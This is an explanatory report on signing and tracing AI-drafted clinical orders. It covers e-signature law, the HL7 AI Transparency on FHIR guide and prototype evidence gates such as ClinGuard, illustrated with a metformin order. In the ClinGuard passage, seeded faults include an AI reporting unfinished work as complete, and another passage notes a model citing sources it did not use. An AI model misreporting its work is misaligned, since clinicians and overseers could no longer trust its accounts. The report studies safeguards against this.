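The most natural reading is that an AI may prepare the form as long as the doctor decides for herself that the patient needs the drug. But the rules date from 2010 and do not mention AI, and software probably cannot be an "agent" in the legal sense. The record may not settle a dispute either, because the audit trail has to identify the person who took each action only "where applicable", and a vendor could argue that an AI draft has no author to record. A hospital that wants to know later which prescriptions began as AI suggestions will have to log that voluntarily.

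### Trial records and hospital charts

The FDA's general rule on electronic signatures, 21 CFR Part 11, dates from 1997. It covers records that FDA regulations require, such as those of drug trials and drug factories, but not ordinary hospital charts. Part 11 requires each signature to be linked to its record so that nobody can remove it or copy it to another record "by ordinary means". A digital signature meets this requirement, but a well-controlled database may be enough where the organisation controls access to the system.

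Part 11 also requires the signed record to show the signer's name, the date and time, and what the signature means, for example authorship, review or approval. Hospitals could usefully adopt this requirement for AI drafts. A physician who signs a note that software wrote might be claiming it as her own account of the visit or only confirming that she found no errors in it, and a colleague who relies on the note would want to know which.

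The main federal rule on hospital charts is a condition of taking part in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled Americans. The Code of Federal Regulations' *42 CFR § 482.24* (2015) requires the person responsible for a service to authenticate each entry, meaning to confirm it in writing or electronically, with the date and time. *42 CFR § 482.24* (2020) adds that the hospital's system must identify authors and protect the integrity of their authentication. Both leave the method to the hospital, so an account name and a protected log can satisfy them.

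The same regulation requires a record to contain information to "support the diagnosis". If the metformin patient's diagnosis list includes kidney disease, the low eGFR must be somewhere in the chart. The diagnosis entry does not have to refer to the result, so a reviewer may have to search for it.

Shared logic faces a stricter test. *42 CFR § 482.24* (eCFR, July 2021 copy) requires a hospital that uses standing orders and protocols to demonstrate that they are consistent with nationally recognised, evidence-based guidelines. Medical staff and the heads of nursing and pharmacy must review them regularly for usefulness and safety. If an AI tool proposed a new protocol for stopping metformin, the hospital would need to produce a guideline that supports it. No comparable passage requires this for a single patient's order. However, the regulation refers to orders and protocols, and a hospital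 could plausibly treat an alert threshold as neither, so moving the metformin warning from 30 to 45 might escape the requirement.

#### Signing without reading

CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, tells hospital inspectors in its guidance that auto-authentication does not satisfy the hospital rule. In auto-authentication, a practitioner authenticates an entry that she cannot review because nobody has transcribed it yet or the system cannot display it. In its manual, CMS also does not count a failure to object within a set time as authentication. A product that made AI drafts final after 48 hours of silence would conflict with this guidance, even if it had clearly warned the clinician.

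Medicare's reviewers apply a similar standard when they decide whether a record supports a payment. *Medicare Signature and Medical Record Authentication* (Mississippi Optometric Association, 2023), a summary for practitioners, lists "Approved by" and "Verified by" as acceptable labels for an electronic signature and "Signed but not read" as unacceptable.

Both standards rule out signatures from clinicians who could not read the entry or who admit that they did not. If a clinician opens an AI-drafted note and signs it two seconds later, the system has still displayed the entry and her signature still carries an acceptable label. An inspector would need viewing times from the audit log to suspect that she had not read the note.

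In its guidance, CMS also tells hospitals to demonstrate how they prevent changes to entries after authentication. This is the closest the Medicare material comes to signature binding. A hospital could do this with a digital signature over each entry, or simply by showing the inspector that its software locks signed notes.

### One PIN for many documents

German doctors sign electronic prescriptions and other documents with an electronic health professional card, the *elektronischer Heilberufsausweis*. The regional medical chambers confirm that the applicant is a doctor before she can receive one. The card holds her private key and produces what EU law calls a qualified electronic signature, which has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. The key belongs to the doctor personally, unlike in the usual arrangement under Part 1311.

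The card can sign in three ways, all of which give each document its own valid signature. With a single signature, the doctor enters her PIN for one document. With a batch signature, she assembles a stack of documents and enters the PIN once. With a "comfort" signature, she leaves the card in its reader, and one PIN entry covers up to 250 signatures within 24 hours, each of which she triggers as she works.

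A doctor who used all 250 in an eight-hour day would have less than two minutes for each document, including time with patients. However, many could be repeat prescriptions that need little thought.

The argument for batch signing is that retyping a PIN takes time, becomes a reflex by the fiftieth entry, and doesn't make a doctor read more carefully. Critics can reply that signing each document separately at least gives her a chance to stop. Part 1311 offers a compromise. A doctor may use one two-factor login to sign several prescriptions, but only if they are for a single patient and she has marked each one as ready while its details were on the screen.

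Part 11 is closer to the German model. Someone who signs a series of records in one session enters both parts of her credential, such as a user name and password, for the first record and only one part for the rest. The rule does not limit how many records she can sign this way. Products like Heidi's can present finished drafts for a whole patient list. If those drafts were prescriptions for controlled drugs, the American prescription rule would prohibit signing for more than one patient with a single approval. The Medicare rule does not prohibit a single approval for a batch of AI-written notes, as long as the clinician was able to review each entry.

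### A duty to review in Texas

Texas was early to write AI review into its health records law. Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since 1 September 2025, lets health care practitioners use AI for diagnostic purposes, including recommending treatment based on a patient's record. They must act within their licence, tell patients about the AI, and review all records created with it according to the Texas Medical Board's standards. The metformin draft would be covered because it recommends treatment based on the chart. An AI scribe that only transcribes a visit may not be, since the section covers diagnostic uses.

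According to a Texas Legislature bill analysis, an earlier version of the bill required practitioners to review AI-created records "to ensure that the data is accurate and properly managed". A House amendment replaced that wording with a reference to the board's standards, and the Texas Health and Safety Code's *Artificial Intelligence in Electronic Health Record* (2026) carries the amended conditions. A practitioner who misses an error therefore has a better defence than under the earlier version, provided that she reviewed the record to those standards.

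The board's own rule partly restores an accuracy requirement. Texas Administrative Code's *Medical Records*, in the version current to March 2025, requires a complete, contemporaneous and legible account of each encounter. Its provision on history and examination findings requires physicians to make sure that pre-populated fields contain "current and accurate patient information". If that phrase extends to a laboratory value that an AI copied into a note, Monday's eGFR of 28 would no longer comply on Thursday, because Wednesday's result had replaced it.

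Courts can impose penalties of up to $5,000 a year for a negligent violation, $25,000 for a knowing one, and $250,000 for knowingly using protected health information for financial gain. A licensing agency can suspend or revoke a licence after three violations. But the AI section does not require practitioners to record that they reviewed anything, so in a dispute both the state and the practitioner would have to rely on whatever the EHR logged.

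### When the clinician can check the reasoning

Under federal law, whether decision-support software is a medical device depends partly on whether a clinician can review its recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts such software from FDA device regulation if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. It must also let the professional "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software when she decides about a patient.

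The FDA revised its guidance on this test in January 2026. Its 2022 guidance had treated software as a device if it gave one specific treatment recommendation instead of a set of options. Under the revision, the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A recommendation to stop metformin in a patient whose eGFR stays below 30 appears to be such a case.

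A vendor thus has a commercial reason to show its evidence. If the tool displays the laboratory result and the label passage, the clinician can check the recommendation against them, and the vendor may avoid device review. Checking is harder when the tool uses a language model, because the model can cite the right passage without having used it to reach its answer. The clinician can judge whether the passage supports the order but cannot inspect how the model weighed it against the rest of the chart.

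The test concerns what the software makes possible when the clinician decides. It doesn't require the clinician to open the sources or the hospital to keep them. It also fits recommendations better than agents. When a program drafts the order and queues it for signature, the clinician has to take an extra step to avoid relying on it, and it is harder to tell from the design alone whether the condition about primary reliance is met.

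The EU's AI Act addresses the same problem by regulating the design of high-risk systems, which include AI in many medical devices. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their life. Article 14 requires them to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Under the same article, they should also remain aware of automation bias.

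Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires that a human overseer be able to reject an AI suggestion, but not that she approve each one before it takes effect. (It requires confirmation by two people only for remote biometric identification.) The logs required by Article 12 are for tracing risks and monitoring the system, and a developer could comply without storing the guideline passage behind each suggestion. These duties apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027, though the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to extend the deadline to 2 August 2028. Makers of these devices are therefore still preparing to comply, and there is no record of enforcement against them under these articles.

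### The end of a federal disclosure rule

The US government is removing its rule about showing the sources behind decision support. Under the HTI-1 regulation, federally certified EHR software has had to describe its predictive tools, such as sepsis alerts, to users since January 2025. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) counts 31 "source attributes", including who built and paid for a tool, the data it learned from, its known risks and how well it performs. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists a bibliographic citation among the items carried over from older decision-support requirements. Users had to be able to open a plain-language description on the screen or through a link.

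These attributes describe a tool in general. For a metformin tool, they might have named the guideline it followed, but they would not have identified Monday's blood test or the edition of the label behind one patient's order. HTI-1 did not provide evidence binding, though a hospital could have used its information to decide whether to trust the tool.

The replacement rule, HTI-5, comes from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme. ONC proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 criteria, along with the AI disclosures it calls "model cards", according to its summary of the proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The final rule removes only 14 criteria, but it still removes the model cards, as well as developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. Most of the rule takes effect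 on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, so the disclosure requirement formally remains in force for a few more weeks.

According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC reasoned that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and federal nondiscrimination rules. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports the savings the government expects from the whole rule.

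Most public commenters opposed the removal. Some replied that the cards' real readers were the committees that buy and oversee software, so counting clicks at the bedside measured the wrong audience. Their argument is persuasive for choosing a tool, but they concede ONC's observation about the clinician who signs. The appeal to the FDA is weaker, since much of the decision support inside an EHR falls outside device review, in part because clinicians can supposedly check its basis themselves. From 28 December, the certification programme will no longer require developers to supply the background information that could help clinicians do so.

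A hospital can still demand the 31 attributes in its purchase contract, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. Large systems have the bargaining power to get them, but a small rural hospital may not. AI tools are also likely to gain more ways to change records. ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), names data connections that "move beyond read-only interactions" as a future priority. These would use FHIR, the standard format for exchanging health data, and could let outside software write to a record as well as read it.

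### Who answers for a bad suggestion

Most of these rules put the clinician's name on the change, and vendors such as Oracle also leave the responsibility with her. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of US physicians, disputes that this should decide who pays when a patient is harmed. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reported in November on an AMA issue brief that assigns separate responsibilities to physicians, AI developers and the organisations that deploy the tools. The brief is an argument about how responsibility should be divided and, despite the article's title, does not change any law.

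The AMA's main premise is that people should be responsible for what they control. A physician does not choose the training data or decide how the hospital connects the tool to its laboratory system. If either causes a fault, the AMA argues, she should not be expected to protect the patient from it. The association represents the physicians who would otherwise be held liable. Imaging Technology News' *AMA Issues New Principles for AI Development, Deployment and Use* reported a similar, earlier commitment by the AMA to seek limits on physicians' liability for using AI.

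In Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency, federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion*, a speaker named Curtis said physicians should understand that they are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes". He also called for laws requiring developers to disclose what their tools can and cannot do. The two positions are compatible if a physician is responsible for her judgment and the developer is responsible for faults it hid from her.

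One objection to dividing liability is that the physician is the last person who can stop a bad order, and she may read less carefully if she expects the vendor to share the cost. An injured patient might also face three defendants who blame one another. But the threat of liability cannot make anyone catch an error that the screen does not show, and a vendor that bears no cost has less reason to fix it.

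Responsibility for the metformin order depends on what went wrong. If the tool attached another patient's eGFR and displayed it under the right name, the developer or the hospital's integration team is the likely source of the harm. If the hospital had switched off a check for newer results, it bears more of the responsibility. If Wednesday's result of 41 was on the page beside the draft, the physician overlooked something she could see. An ordinary signature records only her name in all three cases. A signed evidence list with a saved copy of the display would help a court tell them apart, so careful physicians have a reason to want one.

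In June 2026 the AMA adopted a policy that commits it to working with developers, regulators and medical societies to help write standards for evidence attribution in AI decision support. The policy does not yet include a standard that a hospital could adopt.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | Verified signer | Cryptographic signature | Decision on each item | Stored link to evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
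| DEA, 21 CFR Part 1311 | Yes, including licence and DEA registration | Yes, by the software's key or the doctor's | Yes, she marks each prescription ready | No |
| FDA, 21 CFR Part 11 | Yes, identity | Optional in systems with controlled access | Each signing counts separately, with a lighter login after the first | No |
| Medicare, 42 CFR 482.24 | Yes, by a method the hospital chooses | No | Each entry needs authentication | No, but protocols must match guidelines |
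| German professional card | Yes, including professional status | Yes, by the doctor's key | Not for a batch; comfort signatures need a separate trigger | No |
| Texas SB 1188 | Licensed practitioner, no signature rule | No | Review of all AI-created records, with no set form of proof | No |
| FDA test for decision support | No | No | No | The basis must be open to review, not stored |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 14 (not yet applied to medical devices) | No | No | Power to override, no approval of each output | Event logs, with no duty to keep the evidence for each output |
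| HTI-1 (disclosures end 28 December 2026) | No | No | No | Information about the tool only |

A "yes" in the table means that the law imposes a duty. Part 1311 forbids doctors to lend their tokens, and the Texas statute requires practitioners to carry out a review. Finding out how often residents sign with an attending's token, or how long practitioners spend on the review, requires audit logs, surveys and experiments with clinicians at work.

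## How health data standards record AI involvement and its evidence

After a clinician signs an AI draft, its text appears in the chart next to text that people wrote. Nargesi and colleagues warned in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026 that language models could blend AI and human content, and reviewed technical and policy measures for keeping the AI's part traceable. A doctor who reads "metformin stopped, kidney disease" in a transferred chart may want to know whether a colleague wrote those words or only approved them. Her software can show this only if the sending hospital recorded it in a form that both systems can process.

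HL7, the organisation that maintains the FHIR standard for health data, is developing *AI Transparency on FHIR*, an implementation guide that sets rules for recording AI involvement. FHIR divides a chart into small typed records called resources, such as MedicationRequest for a prescription and Observation for a laboratory result. The guide offers two ways to record AI involvement: a short label on the data, and a separate Provenance record that can list the AI system, the person who checked its output and the information it used.

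HL7 put the guide to a ballot in January 2026 and has since revised it into STU 1, a version for trial use. HL7 had not formally published STU 1 as of 18 November 2026. Its *Validation Results for AITransparency* (2026), a technical report generated that day, includes a request to publish version 1.0.0 but lists no current official version.

### One label for any amount of AI

The label is the code AIAST, short for "Artificial Intelligence asserted". Software puts it in `meta.security`, a field at the top of every resource, so other systems can find it without a second query and without knowing what kind of resource they have received. With the patient, the drug and most other fields left out, the metformin order would look like this:

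```
{
  "resourceType": "MedicationRequest",
  "meta": { "security": [ { "code": "AIAST" } ] },
  "status": "stopped"
}
```

A complete label also identifies the vocabulary that the code comes from.

Sometimes an AI supplies only part of a resource. If the doctor decides to stop metformin herself and the software fills in the reason, the system attaches AIAST to the reason field. It also adds AIAST at the top of the resource, along with a second code, PROCESSINLINE, which indicates that there are labels further down. HL7 gives the example of a diagnostic report in which an AI contributed only the conclusion, a bloodstream infection with *Staphylococcus aureus*.

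Other software can use these labels to filter data. HL7 expects a team training a new AI model to exclude AI-influenced entries. A tool that recommends medications might also exclude them, while a query about a whole population could keep them. However, a program that filters by only the label at the top would discard the doctor's decision to stop metformin along with the AI's reason for it.

AIAST does not show how much the AI contributed or whether anyone reviewed its output. *AI use Transparency in Healthcare* (2025), a blog post by John Moehrke, who co-wrote the guide, distinguishes three cases: an AI creates the data entirely, an AI suggests data that a human then approves, or an AI helps a human who remains the main author. The signed metformin order is the second case. Under STU 1 all three carry the same code, so a reader who sees only that code cannot tell the signed order from one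 that no clinician opened.

A missing label is informative only if the system that produced the data follows the guide. HL7 relies on that system to declare AI involvement, and detecting undeclared AI is outside the guide's scope. The guide does not yet support HL7's older formats, v2 and CDA, so it defines no place for the label if the metformin order leaves the hospital in one of them.

The label also does not distinguish between authors within a single field. If a physician rewrites half the sentences in an AI-drafted paragraph, the label still marks the whole paragraph, so the blending that Nargesi and colleagues describe remains.

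### The metformin order, field by field

A Provenance record points to the data it describes, but the data do not point back. To find the record for the metformin order, another system has to search for it:

`GET /Provenance?target=MedicationRequest/metformin&reason=AIAST`

HL7 provides a full worked example with a human verifier, an AI author, patient data and a prompt. The metformin order, encoded on the same pattern, would have these fields:

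| Field | Content for the metformin order | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `target` | The metformin MedicationRequest | Identifies what the AI created or changed |
| `occurred` | Monday, 09:12 | When the AI did its work |
| `recorded` | Thursday, 10:04 | When the system made this record |
| `reason` | AIAST | Marks the record as one about AI use |
| `agent`, author | The AI tool, with its maker, version and model card | Identifies the AI system |
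| `agent`, verifier | The clinician | Identifies who checked the output |
| `entity`, source | Monday's eGFR of 28 | Patient data the AI received |
| `entity`, derivation | The metformin label effective 4 February 2026 | Reference material the AI received |
| `entity`, derivation | The prompt | Instructions the AI received |

The target can be a single element instead of a whole resource. If the AI wrote only the reason for stopping, an extension lets the record point to that field.

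The two times are the same in HL7's example but three days apart in the metformin case, and that gap should prompt a reviewer to look for newer results. The verifier entry has no time of its own, so the record does not show when the clinician checked the draft unless it also contains her signature.

The AI tool appears as a Device, the resource type FHIR also uses for physical equipment. Its model card is a document that describes the model in general, including who produced it and what data they trained it on. The guide supports two model card formats, one from the software company Hugging Face and one from the Coalition for Health AI, without recommending one over the other.

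A hospital can store the prompt inside the Provenance record or as a separate document that many records share. If someone finds an error in a shared prompt, one query returns every output that used it, but HL7 notes that a reference search cannot find a prompt stored inside a single record. The guide also allows a prompt to include guidelines and other reference material, so a developer might paste the metformin label into the prompt and never list it as a separate entity. When the manufacturer revises the label, the hospital could not search for the orders that relied on the old text.

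The word "verifier" records the clinician's role but, like a signature, does not show how carefully she read the draft. The record also has no standard field for what was on her screen. Data with a named verifier can still contain an error. In one of the guide's examples, an AI converts a PDF laboratory report into FHIR data, and a human is listed as verifier. HL7's November validation report includes a warning that the code and unit for the result, an HbA1c (a measure of long-term blood sugar), do not match, because the code is for a mass concentration and the unit is per cent. An automatic check found this mismatch, which is real although the patient and verifier are made up.

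Wednesday's eGFR of 41 would not appear in the metformin record, because the AI never used it. HL7 suggests that a separate audit trail can record the AI's wider activity, including searches whose results it did not use. This trail could show whether the tool looked for a newer result before the clinician signed, but HL7's guide does not define the audit record, so each vendor would have to design its own.

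At least one product already works this way. Health Samurai's *AI Transparency on FHIR walkthrough* (2026) describes a system by the developer Malte Sussdorff that about ten doctors use in two German practices. The walkthrough is the software company's notes on an August meeting with the people who wrote the guide. The system transcribes speech, replaces identifying details before sending the text to a language model, and turns the model's output into suggested FHIR resources. After the doctor approves a suggestion, the system saves it with a Provenance record. Sussdorff is adding an "AI assisted" marker beside each affected field that doctors can click for details.

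### From the ballot text to STU 1

The ballot text let developers choose between labels and Provenance according to their needs. A system could therefore comply by providing a detailed Provenance record without a label. HL7 explained in a later draft that it did not enforce labels because in some uses they "may have adverse effects", but did not specify them. It acknowledged the drawback that every receiving system would have to check every resource for Provenance.

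Because of that drawback, Moehrke came to support requiring the label, and Health Samurai reports that almost all developers in the project's online discussion were in favour. STU 1 therefore requires the label on every AI-influenced resource but keeps Provenance optional. Sussdorff's product recorded Provenance but no labels, so it would have met the requirements of the ballot text but not those of STU 1. During the August meeting, he opened a ticket to add labels.

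The label at the top also changed meaning. In the ballot text, it meant that an AI had influenced the whole resource, and developers were to use it when an AI was the sole author. It now means that an AI influenced at least part of the resource. This change makes AI involvement easier to find but makes the label vaguer.

HL7 noted in the ballot text that AIAST does not indicate whether a clinician reviewed the output, and set up a list of experimental codes to see which additional labels were useful. According to its change log, HL7 has since removed those codes. It also added an optional field for the AI's confidence in an inference. A metformin suggestion could now carry a confidence score but no standard label for human approval, which has to go in the Provenance record. Moehrke's announcement of the ballot, *Healthcare AI Transparency ballot* (2025), had listed documentation of human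 oversight among the guide's key features.

A system can therefore conform to STU 1 by attaching AIAST to the metformin order and recording nothing else. A reader could then see that an AI was involved, but not which AI it was, whether it used Monday's blood test, or whether a clinician approved the result. HL7 warns that if a search for Provenance returns no results, this means only that nobody recorded the details.

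The difference matters when a model turns out to be faulty. Suppose a vendor discovers in January that one version of its tool had been reading some eGFR results from the wrong column. A hospital that records Provenance can search for that version's Device and get a list of affected orders. A hospital that uses only labels has to check everything any AI tool wrote while that version was in use, including thousands of notes from an unrelated scribe. HL7 acknowledges this limit and advises organisations that need such tracing to require Provenance in their own policies.

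### What FHIR's signature covers

FHIR's Provenance record can hold a digital signature, with fields for the signer and the time. HL7's *StructureDefinition AI Provenance*, a 2025 draft of the guide's technical rules, defines each signature as a "Signature on target". It allows any number of signatures, including none, and the worked example contains none.

The target is the metformin order, but the evidence is in the Provenance record, a different resource, so by the definition above the signature does not cover the evidence. An administrator could replace Monday's eGFR in the list of sources with another result, or delete the prompt, and the signature would still verify.

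Provenance can describe any resource, including another Provenance record, so one remedy within FHIR is to create a second record whose targets are the order and the original Provenance record. The hospital could place the clinician's signature in this second record, where it would cover both the change and the list of sources.

The AIAST label is in the `meta` section. Servers also keep the version number and the time of the last update there, and rewrite both whenever they save the resource. A developer might reasonably exclude `meta` from the signed data so that saving does not break the signature, but anyone with access could then remove the label without invalidating the signature.

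Even a signed list of sources may be weak evidence if it contains only references. HL7's example lists a patient summary and a laboratory result by reference, with no version or hash. A reference such as `Observation/egfr-monday` leads to whatever the server holds at that address today, so it has the same weakness as a web address for the drug label.

FHIR also permits references to a particular version, such as `Observation/egfr-monday/_history/1`. These are better because they give the reviewer the result as it stood on Monday, provided that the server has kept that version and returns it unaltered. A hash of the result lets her check a copy in the same format from a backup, the laboratory or the patient's lawyer, without having to trust the server. FHIR's attachment type, which holds prompts and model cards, has an optional hash field, but it specifies SHA-1. Researchers produced two different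 files with the same SHA-1 hash in 2017, so a hospital would do better to add its own SHA-256 value.

### Why the detail is optional

One reason is size. The ballot text described the fullest level of recording as "very verbose" and suggested that it might not be justified after a model's initial period of use. At the August meeting, a developer described a team that stored references to the exact passages from which each value was extracted. Sam Schifman, another of the guide's authors, replied that the references belong in Provenance because they would otherwise bloat the resource for people who may not need them.

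Schifman's reply also answers the objection about size. Because Provenance is separate, a pharmacy that wants only the order need not download the rest, and a hospital can store a common prompt once and refer to it from every record. The suggestion to stop recording after the initial period is harder to defend. A vendor may change a model or prompt years after launch, and faults can emerge even later. A hospital that had stopped recording would then have no full records from the period under investigation.

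Privacy is a stronger reason to limit what the record includes. A prompt can contain most of a patient's chart, including a psychiatric history unrelated to metformin. If the hospital sends an outside pharmacy the Provenance record with the prompt inside it, the pharmacy receives all of this. STU 1 advises organisations to protect prompts that contain sensitive information. A hospital could do this and still preserve the evidence by keeping the prompt under tighter access rules and putting only a salted hash in the record it sends.

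Developers also worry about how much work implementation takes. At a testing event in September 2025, Moehrke heard that Provenance is hard to use because nothing in a resource shows that a Provenance record exists for it. He considered this an education problem. The label now shows that a record exists, and FHIR has a search option that returns resources together with their Provenance. Moehrke's view is supported by the experience of Sussdorff, who needed about an hour with an AI coding agent to plan the change across his product and a day to build it. But his product serves two practices, and one developer controls the whole chain. A large vendor with more than a hundred AI features, several of which pass data to one another, has more work to do.

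The guide is least complete on chains of AI models. At the August meeting, the developers discussed a telephone agent that fills out a questionnaire for a patient. Gino Canessa of Microsoft pointed out that this would need separate Provenance records for the AI that transcribed the call, the AI that extracted the facts and the AI that filled in the form. The guide doesn't explain how to link these records, and Moehrke planned to add a note saying that this version doesn't cover such chains. Sussdorff's team saves each transcript as a separate resource with its own Provenance. If a metformin dose is wrong, a reviewer can then see whether the speech software transcribed it incorrectly or the language model changed it.

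These objections justify leaving Provenance out for minor changes, such as a reformatted telephone number. They are much weaker for a change that already needs a clinician's approval. The system needs the signer's identity and the AI's input for the metformin order, and saving them adds little to the time the clinician spends on the decision. HL7 allows a hospital, a regulator or another implementation guide to require Provenance for orders, diagnoses and shared rules, and to accept a label alone elsewhere.

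### Suggestions that leave no trace

A Provenance record must have a target, so it works best for AI output that is saved in the chart. In one of HL7's scenarios, an AI analyses a patient's new laboratory results before an appointment and proposes actions for the clinician to consider. The clinician discusses these with the patient and writes a report with the AI's help. The report has a label and a Provenance record, but the system discards the earlier analysis, so a reviewer cannot compare what the AI proposed with what the clinician decided.

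Rejected drafts can disappear in the same way. If doctors reject nine of every ten suggestions to stop metformin, the chart may contain only the one they accepted, and the hospital could conclude that the tool is usually right.

*A global log for medical AI* (Noori et al., 2025) proposes MedLog, a protocol that records uses of a model instead of starting from the resulting data. Each time a clinical AI model runs, the system would log the model, its user, the inputs and the outputs, and could later add the patient's outcome and any feedback. A rejected metformin draft would therefore leave an entry. To limit storage, organisations could log only a sample of uses, chosen according to risk. Sampling is adequate for estimating how often doctors reject a tool's suggestions, but poorly suited to sign-off, because the order that harmed a patient may not be in the sample.

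## Prototypes that tie a suggestion to its medical evidence

A Provenance record describes a change the system has already saved. Several designs from 2026 would instead hold the change back until software has checked the evidence for it, and most would also wait for a clinician's approval. None of the papers reports that its design has been used in patient care.

### Three signed statements for one prescription

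Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, argues that institutions ask a physician for independent evidence when she does something consequential, such as prescribing an opioid, rather than supervising her thoughts. The paper applies this approach to AI agents, which may plan freely but cannot carry out a high-risk action themselves. In its clinical example, an agent has decided that a patient needs a controlled drug, which could be the oxycodone discussed earlier.

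1. The agent tells a central program, the hub, that it wants to prescribe. The hub returns a random identifier for this one intended action and a list of the statements it needs.
2. The agent asks three separate services for those statements: the EHR, a drug-interaction service and a service that checks DEA licences.
3. Each service puts its own name, the identifier, an expiry time and its finding into a message, and signs the whole message with its own private key. The agent carries the messages but has no keys, so it cannot forge or edit them.
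4. The hub verifies the signatures and checks that every message carries the right identifier, that none has expired and that none is missing.
5. The hub applies a fixed rule to the findings. It permits the prescription only if the interaction service has cleared the drug, the DEA licence is valid and covers the drug's schedule, and the patient is at least 18. For a patient transferred from elsewhere, it also needs a signed receipt for the release of earlier records. Otherwise it refuses.
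6. The hub issues the prescription, or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so, and logs the decision with the signed statements.

The identifier stops an agent from reusing a clearance that it obtained for another prescription. The expiry time would help in the metformin case if a hospital added a service that signs the patient's latest eGFR. Monday's message with the value 28 would have expired by Thursday, so the agent would have to fetch a new one. The new value would be 41, so the order to stop the drug would fail a rule that requires a value below 30.

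However, the statements contain only verdicts, not the medical evidence behind them. The interaction service reports that it has cleared the drug, but not which version of its database it used. The sample message includes neither the drug nor the patient, so the hub has to tie both to the identifier when issuing it, and the service has to check those exact details. Otherwise an agent might obtain clearance for one dose and prescribe another.

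The sample rule also does not require the clinician to sign the order, only to hold a valid licence. Part 1311 requires that signature for a controlled drug. A hospital could add it as a fourth statement, covering the full order and its identifier. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that unusual cases may need human review, and that the hub can verify who signed a statement but not whether it is true. The code has been public since May 2026, but the paper reports no measurements.

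### A gate that has approved nothing

Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026), in *ClinGuard*, built and tested a gate for tasks such as finding a nursing facility for a patient leaving hospital. An AI model drafts each action, and a separate program, the sentinel, checks the draft in five stages: permissions, the source behind each claim, the hospital's and insurer's rules, completeness, and who must sign it. The sentinel then approves the draft, returns it for revision, or blocks it and passes it to a person. High-risk orders stay as drafts until an authorised clinician signs them.

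ClinGuard comes closer than the prescribing example to binding a suggestion to its evidence. It hashes the patient data as they stood when the AI made its proposal, and a log entry ties that hash to the hashes of the proposal, the sentinel's assessment and the final action. The design also calls for an outside witness to hold the log's latest hash.

To test the sentinel, the team took 200 proposals for synthetic patients and 100 based on MIMIC-IV-FHIR, a research collection of hospital records. They introduced five faults into each proposal: a missing required document, an invented policy identifier, a skipped checkpoint, outdated patient data, and unfinished work reported as complete. The sentinel caught 91.1% of the 1,000 faults in the synthetic set and 87.4% of the 500 in the MIMIC set. A fault counted as caught only if the relevant check fired on the altered proposal and not on the original.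 In the synthetic set, the sentinel caught at least 99% of each kind of fault except missing documents. It caught only 56.5% of those, because a required pre-admission document was already absent from every original.

No proposal in the test reached approval, partly because the records lacked forms and insurance details. The experiment therefore shows that the sentinel can detect specific faults, but not that it can let a sound change through. The faults also came from the list the sentinel was built to check, and the team acknowledges needing an independent set of faults. Three authors are inventors on a related patent application.

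The checks took about a tenth of a second, a small delay compared with the roughly 27 seconds the AI model needed to write a draft. Writing to a commercial EHR is a larger problem. Vendors restrict such access, so the team has specified that part but not built it. A trial at Duke is planned.

### Refusing an order when evidence is missing

*Logit-Boundary Geometric Belief Interfaces and Sparse Sheaf-Enclave Protocols* (Spivey and Huang, 2026) describes a similar refusal for metformin. Suppose someone proposes a metformin order at a hospital whose policy requires a recent kidney test. The software classifies the test as present, expired or missing. If the test is missing, the software sends the order to quarantine or review. It may save a record of its refusal, but it does not save the order.

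In the paper's second example, a clinician proposes amoxicillin for a patient with a confirmed penicillin allergy. The software returns an error, and the order can proceed only if a named clinician overrides it and a Provenance record shows who did so. The paper also describes mathematical consistency tests and secure hardware to support these checks, most of which have been designed but not built.

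Refusing a change when evidence is missing is a sensible default for starting metformin, but it can be harmful for stopping it. If the laboratory connection fails and the software cannot find an eGFR, it blocks the order to stop, and the patient keeps taking a drug that may be dangerous. ClinGuard has the same problem, because it authorises nothing when it cannot write to its log. A hospital using either design would need a way to enter urgent orders manually, with a signed reason each time.

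Spivey and Huang, who work for an imaging company, tested one small AI model on 256 synthetic tasks, each under three conditions. All 768 outputs failed before the software ran any medical checks. It could not parse 369 of them, and the other 399 had the wrong structure. The software kept all of them out of the record, but the test cannot show whether it would distinguish a safe order from an unsafe one.

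Two further designs have been proposed but not built. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, 2026), which uses osteoporosis care as its example, proposes registering each AI capability as a "skill" with its permitted uses, supporting studies and known failures. Software would block any use outside those limits and require a clinician to confirm high-risk decisions. The log would record hashes of the input data and which versions of the skill and its rules were used. Much of the registered evidence concerns the tool in general, so the clinician would still need the particular result and guideline passage supporting an order.

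*An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support* (Alu, 2026) proposes an AI model that would answer only from a curated library, which records each source's version, section and strength of evidence. Before the clinician sees an answer, a second AI, called a critic, would check that the cited text supports it. The log would hold the retrieved sentences and hashes of the patient data. But the system only gives advice, so the clinician would enter and sign any resulting order elsewhere.

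| Design | Evidence required | Clinician's approval | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salfeld-Nebgen | Signed statements from three services | Absent from the sample rule | Public code, no measurements |
| Wu, Nagori and colleagues (ClinGuard) | A source for each claim and current patient data | Required for high-risk orders | Built and bench-tested, without writing to an EHR |
| Spivey and Huang | Whatever local policy names, such as a kidney test | Required | Mostly a design; one model tested, no output accepted |
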